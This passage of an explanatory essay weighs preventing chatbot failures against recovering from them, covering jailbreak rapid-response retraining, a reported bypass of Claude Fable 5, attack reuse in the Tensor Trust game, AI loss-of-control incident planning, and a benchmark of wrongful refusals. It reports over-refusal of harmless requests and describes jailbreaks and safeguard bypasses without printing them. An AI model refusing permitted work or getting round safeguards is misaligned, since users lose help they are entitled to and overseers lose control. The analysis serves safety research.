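A third test is closest to a chatbot conversation, because the AI could only give advice. Another language model played the driver and decided whether to follow it. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% when ReGuard stepped in at predicted danger. With a driver that listened only to advice that sounded urgent, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its advice in capitals. But the researchers had told ReGuard which way the car should turn, so it only had to persuade the driver. A chatbot talking to a distressed person also has to work out what would help.

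### What a conversation lacks

Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator with reliable safety outcomes and that they trained it for one fixed definition of failure. Conversations usually lack both. A simulator can detect a collision, but none can reliably determine whether a month of encouragement would leave a real person delusional. The definition of failure can also vary between users, because whether information is harmful can depend on who asks for it.

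The margin is also hard to measure. A cart that is $5 over budget is closer to safety than one that is $20 over, but there is no equally clear scale for the distance between a user's odd idea and a dangerous delusion. A classifier's score could stand in for that distance, but the guardrail would then learn to keep the score low, which may not keep the user safe.

The safety value also depends only on the worst moment, so a chatbot that encourages a delusion once and then corrects itself gets the same value as one that encourages it just as strongly for fifty turns. That makes sense for a car crash, but a user's delusion can grow with every reply. A guardrail for conversations would need to add up the harm over time, so that recovering after three unsafe turns counts as better than recovering after thirty. In this research, "recovery" mostly means escaping from danger before anything has gone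 wrong.

Planning ahead may also be unnecessary for jailbreaks. Refusing an attacker is nearly always safe, so the guardrail doesn't have to search for a better action. Planning would be more useful with vulnerable users, whom a blunt refusal can harm, but outcomes are also hardest to simulate in those cases.

### Repairing the whole service

Correcting one conversation leaves the same weakness in place for everyone else. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed that developers expect new jailbreaks and prepare to block each one soon after it appears. Software generates many similar attacks from a few examples, and the developer uses them to retrain a guard model. In the paper's tests, this greatly reduced the success rate of the known attacks and also helped against variations not in the training data. The retrained guard refused harmless requests only slightly more often.

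This approach depends on somebody noticing the attack. It is also least useful when a single successful attack can cause serious harm, because the repair only protects against later attempts.

The repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 applied a similar idea. Amazon researchers had found a bypass that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter imposing export controls gave no specific details of its concern, and the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities.

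Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour and restored the model 19 days after suspending it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that its researchers consider both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic reports how often the new classifier blocks the original technique but gives no figure for variations on it. *Rapid Response* tests variations separately, because an attacker who finds one method blocked is likely to try something similar.

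The government's decision to lift the controls on June 30 depended on more than the classifier. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on future releases, and disclose malicious use of the models.

The suspension affected every user of Fable 5, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was hampering defensive work. It may also have done little to hinder attackers, because in the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability, every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but others can check it because those models were publicly available.

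Developers will probably have to keep repairing safeguards after they fail. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argued in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can guarantee protection against attackers who adapt. CybersecAsia reports that the institute recommends constant testing and updates rather than seeking perfect prevention. CybersecAsia also reports that British government testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, and that OpenAI added more detection systems and defences to GPT-5.6.

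Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same work. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

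The scale rates jailbreaks by what they give an attacker and how quickly they could become a real-world problem. Brooks's report would score very low because he wasn't attacking anything and had gained no dangerous ability. To respond to cases like his, support staff would need a different scale, based on how badly the chatbot had harmed the user, whether the harm was continuing, and how many other users might be being harmed in the same way.

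## When does faster recovery reduce harm more than better prevention?

A company with limited money and staff has to choose between making failures rarer and ending them sooner. The better choice depends mainly on how much of the harm comes from the first unsafe answer. A simple formula, which includes the severity of a failure that the availability formula leaves out, shows this:

expected harm = *p* × (*h*₀ + *h*₁ × *L*)

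Here *p* is the chance that a conversation contains a failure, *h*₀ is the harm of the first unsafe answer, *h*₁ is the harm of each further unsafe turn, and *L* is the number of those further turns. If the model never relapses, *L* is one less than the misalignment length, which also counts the first unsafe answer. Prevention lowers *p*, and faster recovery lowers *L*.

The table shows two cases with illustrative numbers. In both, *p* is 0.05 and *L* is 10. The dangerous instructions do nearly all their harm in the first answer, while the delusion grows with each reply.

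| | Dangerous instructions | Growing delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of the first unsafe answer (*h*₀) | 100 | 1 |
| Harm of each further unsafe turn (*h*₁) | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harm at the start | 5.5 | 5.05 |
| After halving *p* | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| After cutting *L* to 2 | 5.1 | 1.05 |
| After doing both | 2.55 | 0.5 |

Halving *p* always halves the expected harm. Faster recovery can remove only the harm that comes after the first answer, which is 9% of the total for the instructions and 99% for the delusion. With these changes to *p* and *L*, faster recovery reduces harm more whenever the first answer does less harm than six further unsafe turns.

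The two improvements may not be equally difficult. Where prevention already works well, halving *p* again may be hard while recovery still has plenty of room to improve. Claude Opus 4.1 was in this position on self-harm, since it handled single messages well but did badly in Anthropic's prefilling test.

A company can also lower *h*₀, the harm of the first answer. If an output monitor halved it by cutting off the dangerous instructions early, expected harm would fall from 5.5 to 3, almost as much as if *p* had halved. This depends on the crucial step coming late in the answer.

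### Attackers who start again

The formula treats each conversation separately, but an attacker can start new ones. If an attacker wants 11 unsafe replies and *L* is 10, one failed conversation supplies them all. When *L* is 2, each failed conversation supplies three, so the attacker needs four failures. If the chance of failure *p* is 5% per conversation, that takes 80 conversations on average instead of 20. Halving *p* while leaving *L* at 10 would raise the average only to 40.

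Faster recovery therefore looks better against this attacker than the formula implies, but only if each conversation has an independent chance of success. Someone with a jailbreak that works every time needs just four conversations instead of one. If the attacker needs only a single answer, lowering *L* doesn't slow them down at all.

Users with delusions also return for new conversations. If the chatbot corrects itself on Monday and encourages the same belief on Tuesday, the harm continues even though both conversations are short. For these users, *L* should count unsafe turns across all their conversations.

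### Harm that takes many answers

The formula also adds up harm turn by turn, but some misuse does no damage until the attacker has collected enough information. If a plan needs five unsafe answers, faster recovery that cuts the number given in a conversation from 11 to three could prevent the entire harm, even if it would be irreversible. This works only if the company also stops the attacker from getting the missing answers elsewhere.

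Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model this kind of harm. They imagine novices who need at least two weeks, and many requests to a chatbot, to have any chance of causing a disaster. The yearly risk is

risk = number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

An attacker's chance of success rises with the time they spend, and safeguards make each step take longer. An attacker who needs 100 useful requests and makes five a day would take 20 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards adds 40 days in total, the same work would take 60 days, and many attackers will have given up by then.

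In this model, recovery works by using up the attacker's time. An account ban forces the attacker to get a new account, which is harder if the hypothetical developer checks identities. The developer also retrains its models and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so a jailbreak may stop working within a day of the developer finding it.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if someone found a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards at once. With their example numbers, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to use what they learned. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be fast enough.

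They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they concede that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm or when the harm comes quickly. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a response that took a month would come too late.

### One detected failure can prevent others

Detecting a failure can also lower *p* in later conversations by revealing a weakness. In the dangerous-instructions case, cutting *L* from 10 to 2 reduces harm by only 0.4 units per conversation. But if one detected failure lets the company halve *p* for all users, harm falls by 2.75 units per conversation from then on. A monitor may therefore be worth running even if it flags an answer too late to help in that conversation.

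Evidence from an online game suggests that defenders do learn in this way. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, a game in which players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to break into other players' accounts. Players could read every attack against their own account. Those who returned within a week of a breach changed their defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. Players chose when and how to change their defences, so this fall is not a clean measure of a repair's effect.

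Players also learned how to attack from the same records. Within a week, they reused 10% of the attacks that had broken their defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks circulating at the time that had never reached them. They seldom reused failed attacks, even when the model's reply had made the attack look successful. Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking others.

The game rewarded attacks, so a chatbot company's customers would probably reuse them less often. Ordinary users also can't see records of other people's jailbreaks. The finding matters more when companies publish jailbreaks or share them with one another. Chen and colleagues suggest testing reports that describe a technique without giving its full text.

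Flags can also help attackers, because someone who sees exactly when an answer stops can reword the request and try again. The game data doesn't measure this effect. Vague notices and delayed bans reveal less, but they leave innocent users confused, as Mike Loukides would have been if his error message hadn't given a reason.

A repair can have side effects too. *PatchBench* (2026) collects verified cases in which a model gave clearly harmful help, for researchers to repair by changing the model's internal activations. Because each case includes the prompt that caused it, researchers can check whether a repair also damages the model's answers to similar prompts.

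### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means trying to prevent harm, with resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering from it. He thought society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but that resilience was usually better.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what could go wrong, how likely it is and how to stop it without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight but plenty of general resources, such as knowledge, money and capable organisations, that people can apply to problems nobody predicted.

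Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book and four others, summarises when Wildavsky would choose each strategy:

| | People know what to do about it | People don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **The problem is predictable** | Anticipation | Mostly resilience |
| **The problem is unpredictable** | Mostly resilience | Resilience |

Requests for weapon instructions belong largely in the top left. Developers know which information is dangerous and that the model should withhold it, although they can't predict every jailbreak. Delusions were much harder to foresee. Few people would have predicted a case like Allan Brooks's, and the right reply to such a user is still uncertain. Wildavsky's rule therefore leads to the same strategy as the formula in both cases, but it is based on what developers know rather than on when the harm occurs.

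Wildavsky's rule would favour resilience against a new and unpredictable kind of dangerous information, but recovery within the conversation could achieve almost nothing if one answer did all the harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) allowed for something like this in an earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They wrote that when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

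Short objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society but says little about how they are distributed, so people harmed by an experiment may not benefit from what others learn from it. Short also objects that Wildavsky assumes companies' short-term interests are compatible with the kind of trial and error that improves safety, which research has often failed to confirm. Both objections apply to chatbots. OpenAI may have learned a lot from Brooks's delusion, but Brooks suffered it and had trouble getting the company to read his report.

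Wildavsky's argument also has little direct evidence behind it. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), in *The Rise of Resilience*, report that Wildavsky's book won much praise but never led to much empirical work. They describe a range of abilities, from preventing something bad, to keeping it from getting worse, to recovering afterwards. Reducing *L* falls in the middle of that range, since it stops further harm but doesn't repair the harm the user has already suffered.

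### Information that no one can take back

The best argument for prevention is that nobody can make a user forget a dangerous answer, and the user may pass it on to people who never used the chatbot. A large *h*₀ represents this in the formula, but the formula may still understate the problem. If one answer could contribute to thousands of deaths, a company can't average out the harm over many safe conversations.

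Recovery can still limit the damage when the attacker needs more help, and a service-wide repair protects against the next attacker. Neither reduces the harm of a complete answer that someone already has. Other people can reduce that harm by making the information less useful. Clymer and colleagues mention finding and fixing weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which makes an attack less likely to succeed and can limit the damage if it does. This lowers *h*₀ without changing the chatbot, but the work has to happen before anyone uses the information.

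*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies a similar idea to a more extreme problem, AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. It separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan is useless for the second kind, so the paper recommends changing the surroundings in advance to make regaining control costly rather than impossible, for example by giving people a physical way to shut down power infrastructure.

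The harm from a disclosure also depends on whether people could get the same information elsewhere. Weaker public models could have provided most of what the bypass of Claude Fable 5 revealed, so *h*₀ was probably small even though the information could not be taken back. A company that treated every disclosure as catastrophic would put too much effort into preventing harmless ones.

### The cost of false alarms

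Faster recovery usually requires a monitor, which will also interrupt harmless conversations. Suppose the monitor raises ten false alarms for every failure it catches. In the delusion case, cutting *L* from 10 to 2 prevents 80 units of harm per failure, so the monitor is worthwhile if each false alarm harms the user by less than 8 units. In the instructions case, the same cut prevents only 8 units, so each false alarm must do less than 0.8 units of harm.

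For dangerous instructions, a monitor that acts only after the first answer is therefore hard to justify unless it also leads to repairs or bans. A monitor that stops the first answer could save up to 110 units per failure, so the company could accept much more inconvenience to harmless users.

### Does good recovery excuse weak prevention?

A company that recovers quickly might let its prevention decline. Ale and colleagues warn that being able to rebuild bridges is no reason to let them collapse, and the same applies here. Under the formula, if *L* fell from 10 to 2 in the delusion case, *p* could rise from 5% to 24% before expected harm returned to its old level. In the instructions case, *p* could rise only to 5.4%.

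Total harm would be the same in the delusion case, but nearly five times as many people would have a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged a false belief. Most would suffer less than before, but some who would previously have been safe would now be harmed. Whether that is acceptable depends on fairness, which the formula doesn't account for.

The calculation also assumes that recovery stays fast as failures become more common. That may hold for a model that corrects itself, but human reviewers can handle only so many cases. If failures increase fivefold, the queue grows, users wait longer, and *L* rises again. Wildavsky (1979) made a similar point in *Trial Without Error*, a letter written just after the Three Mile Island accident. He favoured resilience but thought that relying on it alone would overload people's capacity to respond. He proposed guarding in advance against the most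 likely or most dangerous problems and dealing with the rest as they occurred.

Better prevention can also weaken recovery, because it leaves fewer failures to learn from. To collect 50 failures for training and testing, a company needs about 1,000 conversations if 5% of them fail, but about 100,000 if 0.05% fail. Prefilling and deliberate attacks can supply more examples, but these may differ from the failures that real users cause. Staff also get less practice when they rarely handle incidents.

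A company can guard against both problems by setting separate limits. It could decide, for instance, never to accept a higher rate of first failures in exchange for better recovery, and to keep running its recovery tests however much prevention improves. These limits would rule out some trades that the formula favours, but a company doesn't know *h*₀ and *h*₁ well enough to rely on those trades.

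### Recovering from a wrongful refusal

Refusing a harmless request is also a failure. The harm per conversation is usually small, but wrongful refusals can affect many people and continue for several turns. A nurse who is refused an answer about overdoses may explain why they need the information and be refused again. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) finds that when a refusal is repeated word for word, the user either escalates or leaves. It recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and offering another way forward.

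*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, April 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models become helpful once a user explains a harmless purpose. It starts with 398 requests that look harmful, such as how to impersonate a celebrity on social media. Each has a harmless purpose, in this case a marketing course. A simulated user followed up in different ways, producing 5,970 conversations with 14 models.

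For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of information that the user legitimately needed, leaving out any that could enable misuse. They then measured how much of the list the model covered. A separate model scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a conversation counted as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more.

The first replies covered only 10.5–37.6% of the checklist. Coverage rose to about 25–72% when the user stated the harmless purpose in the first message, so the first replies had left out information the models could provide. In conversations where the user clarified the purpose later, coverage reached 37–75%. All but one of the models covered more this way than when the user stated the purpose at the start, although several replies also have more room for information than one.

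The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Checklist covered, first reply | Checklist covered, with clarification | Harmful first replies | Harmful conversations, with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
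| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Every model became more helpful, but the loss of safety varied enormously. Zheng and colleagues use the term "unsafe recovery" for cases like Qwen3-Next-80B, where harmful replies increased out of proportion to the gain in helpfulness. They also describe "redundant recovery", in which a model seems to help more but largely repeats what it has already said. GPT-5-mini did this more than the other commercial models.

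The clarifications probably caused only part of the rise in harmful replies. A conversation with several replies has more chances to include a harmful one. Across the 14 models, the average harmfulness score also rose when the simulated user never explained the purpose, by a little under half as much as it did with clarification.

A complete refusal at the start gave no lasting protection. Once the user clarified, conversations that began with one ended with about the same harmfulness scores as those that began with a helpful answer.

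How much a reply covered depended heavily on what the user said. Explaining the purpose of the request raised coverage by 16.4 percentage points relative to the model's average, while arguing with the refusal or merely rewording the request lowered it by 7.1 points without making the reply any safer. Replies to remarks such as "I see, okay" covered even less. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as suspicion of users who pause, but a simpler explanation is that such remarks don't ask for anything.

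If a model reliably changes course after an explanation, its developer can make the first reply more cautious, because a wrongful refusal would last only one turn. But an attacker can offer the same explanation. Although the harmless purposes in the benchmark were genuine by design, a chatbot can't check whether someone is really taking a marketing course.

A model may not have to trust the user's story to cover much of a checklist, because the checklists contain only information that serves the harmless purpose. The marketing student could learn how parody accounts work and why a celebrity's style is distinctive, but someone planning a fraud would gain little from the same answer.
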